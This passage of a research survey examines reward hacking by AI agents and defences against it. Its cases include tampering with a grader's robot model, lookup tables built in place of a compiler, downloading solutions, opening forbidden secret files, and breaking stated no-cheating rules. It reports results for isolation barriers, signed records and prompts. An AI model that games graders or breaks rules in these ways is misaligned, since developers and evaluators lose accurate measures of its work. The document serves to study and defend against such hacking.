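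A language model that saw only the task, the transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time, missing most of the exploits and flagging most of the honest runs. This figure is only loosely comparable with the 96%, because it comes from a separate sample of 40 runs and a simpler yes-or-no question. It is also below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the transcripts in this sample were unusually misleading. Still, a transcript often cannot show which files the grader read or whether an attempted exploit affected the score.

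### What isolation removes

Zheng and colleagues also estimated how many of the exposed tasks each of six common barriers would have protected on its own.

| Barrier | Exposed tasks it would have protected |
|---|---|
| Grading in a separate environment | 82% to 95% on each of I1 to I4 |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Most of the same effect on I1 |
| Making the task's files read-only | About a third on I2 |
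| Running the agent without administrator rights | About half on I1 and I2 |
| Restricting system calls and privileges | About 2% |
| Blocking the network | About 2% |

Only the separate grading environment removed exposures on I3, I4 and I6, and no barrier affected I5 or I7. Moving a grader to another machine does not stop it from accepting a crash as a pass or accepting work that fails to achieve the task's purpose.

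The researchers worked out which recorded exploits each barrier would have blocked, but did not rerun the agents with that barrier in place. The estimates therefore leave out whatever the agents would have tried next. This omission may matter a great deal, since the agents in *Avalon-M1* turned to the network after the developers removed the later project history.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) recommends copying only the expected outputs to a new sandbox for grading, but warns that those outputs can still manipulate the grader, as the submission did in the Lean run. In another run that Zheng and colleagues describe, the agent had to write a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. When the grader ran the program, the program changed the grader's model of the robot to make the robot almost weightless, so that nearly any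 movement would pass. The agent had written only its submission and a scratch file. A model that read the submission and its edit history identified the hack.

These results suggest that flow control can prevent most hacks that depend on seeing hidden files or tampering with the grader. But Zheng and colleagues describe failures of semantic adequacy as the largest class of real reward hacking, and none of the barriers prevented those. They do not report what share of all hacks the barriers would have prevented together.

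The table also makes the limit look sharper than it is. Taint tracking can reveal that a crash leads to a passing score, but someone then has to repair the grader. The billing run counts as a failure of both I1 and I7, because recognising the leak required judging what the downloaded files were.

### Leaks in training environments

The developers of *Avalon-M1* counted how many environments needed at least one repair of each kind. Some environments appear in more than one row.

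| Fault | Environments |
|---|---|
| Feedback, metadata or errors revealed the answer or hidden tests | 60 |
| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| A program meant to be written from scratch handed its work to an existing one | 15 |
| The agent could recover the solution from files, history or the network, or the grader trusted something the agent could change | 14 |
| The reward paid for inactivity, losing play or extra tool calls | 11 |
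| A program could store the answers to public tests | 2 |

Leaks were the most common fault by this count, but Zheng and colleagues found that semantic failures were the most common kind of hack. Both findings can be true because few agents may use the answers an environment leaks, while a weak scoring rule can affect every run.

One environment asked for a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible tests of one kind expected the driver to reject a program. A driver that rejected everything earned about four fifths of each of the three highest scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. The best honest driver scored 0.37. No hidden information was involved, so the remedy had to change the score. One formula that the developers adopted for such cases is

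share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1.

Always rejecting gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

A replacement test can detect a shortcut only if it changes something the shortcut depends on. In another environment, the agent had to write a compiler, but it ran an existing one on the public test programs and stored the results in a table. The developers already regraded submissions on altered copies of those programs, much as in a replacement test, but they had changed only the names and spacing. The table still matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest compiler. When the developers changed the programs' structure, for instance by adding redundant parentheses, the table failed on 98.6% of them.

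The agents had administrator rights inside their sandbox, so the developers trusted nothing in it. They kept the reference answers on a server outside the sandbox, added hidden tests only at grading time, and checked important files from outside against a list made during setup. They chose not to withhold grades when a barrier failed, because an agent could otherwise break a barrier on purpose to avoid a bad grade.

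Network access needed detailed rules. In one environment, downloads accounted for 11 of 19 perfect scores. The developers could not always cut off the network, so they routed all traffic through an outside program that allows or blocks individual sites and addresses, and they tightened its rules before the agent's first command. Even a trusted software registry could supply a later version of the project the agent was repairing, so the rules had to block that project and its copies by name.

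*Maco-RL* (2026) reports similar leaks, in which models took solutions from project histories, leftover build files and duplicate source folders. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using a dedicated agent to attack the environments and repairing what it found until none of its exploits worked. This helps find unforeseen channels, but a policy in training makes many more attempts and may find channels the attacker missed.

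### Rewards from a signed record

*Signed RL Environments* tries to prevent the agent from falsifying the evidence used to compute its reward. Every command and network request passes through a program outside the agent's reach, which records it with a cryptographic signature before it takes effect, so any later change to the record is detectable. After the run, a grader with no network connection computes the reward from the signed record and the final state of the task's services, without relying on the agent's account or the wording of its commands. To decide whether the agent opened a forbidden file, for example, the grader checks whether the operating system reported that the file was opened.

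Before release, each grader must give full marks to honest solutions and zero to a set of scripted cheats. The three published tasks come with 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats, such as faking a test run or sending out an encoded secret.

In one task, the agent has to replace a leaked key throughout a company's systems without opening the files that hold other services' secrets. Agents opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 runs: Claude Haiku 5.5 in 7 of 8, Sonnet 5.5 in 3 of 8 and Opus 5.5 in 1 of 8. They searched the whole project for the old key, often as a last check that no copies remained. Some left the forbidden file out of the displayed results, but the search had already opened it. A grader that examined only the final state would have missed these violations.

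These agents resemble the idle reader, because the secrets probably had no effect on their work. The rule against opening the file is deliberately stricter than noninterference. Flowsh would also have labelled the results of such a search as secret, even if every displayed line came from a public file. The designers added a paragraph that listed the files the agent could search and said that filtering the results did not make a wider search acceptable. In 24 runs with that paragraph, no agent opened a forbidden file.

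The design depends on conditions that may not hold elsewhere. The program that watches the forbidden files runs in the agent's own container and is protected only because the agent lacks administrator rights. The *Avalon-M1* agents had those rights. The scripted cheats cover only what somebody has thought of. An early version of the grader gave full marks to a script that stored the new key backwards. In 127 runs on eight tasks, Opus 5.5 took no shortcut that the graders would have rewarded, but nobody has yet trained a policy against these graders, which would be a harder test.

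### Telling agents not to cheat

An instruction is much easier to add than a barrier. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security challenges from the Cybench benchmark. In each challenge, the model has to exploit a flaw in a program to find a hidden string of text. The models could search the web, where people have published solutions. One prompt had no rule about cheating, a second prohibited looking up the solution or reading it from the test system, and a third listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure. The researchers used a model judge, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers to identify cheating.

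| | No rule | Short rule | Detailed rule with a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 11 of 185 (5.9%) |
| Tasks solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The first prompt did not tell the models not to search for solutions, so the 37.1% is more a measure of the scores' reliability than of disobedience. It is far higher than earlier estimates. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in 2025 that at least 0.3% of their Cybench records contained a success due to cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues' comparable figure is 78 of 506 runs, or about 15%. They attribute the gap partly to their broader definition of cheating and partly to their use of a prompt that did not forbid it.

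They also say that cheating inflated scores by up to five times, which is probably too high. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks under the first prompt, only two of them without cheating. Under the short rule it passed eleven, nine of them without cheating. It could evidently solve many of the tasks whose answers it had looked up, so its original score was close to its real ability. The 21 models with valid results under both prompts show the same pattern. They passed 205 tasks without the rule and 204 with it, while cheated passes fell from 75 to 30. Like the copier whose bug report is always right, an agent can use a forbidden source that it doesn't need.

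The rules worked better on some channels than on others. The number of runs in which the agent searched the web for the solution fell from 161 under the first prompt to 25 under the third. The number in which it searched the test system for the answer rose from 15 to 29 under the short rule and 20 under the detailed one. These counts are small, and each model tried each task only once per prompt, so the increase may be due to chance. But seven models that never searched the test system under the first prompt did so under the strictest one. In seven runs under that prompt, the agent mentioned the rule and then broke it.

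Kouremetis and colleagues recommend such prompts as a first layer of protection, but not as a substitute for barriers. They cite *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which compared an ordinary test environment with one that had protected files, stricter grading and less file access. The stronger barriers reduced exploits by 87.7%. But the benchmark had no internet access, so it did not test barriers against web searches, the main way of cheating on Cybench.
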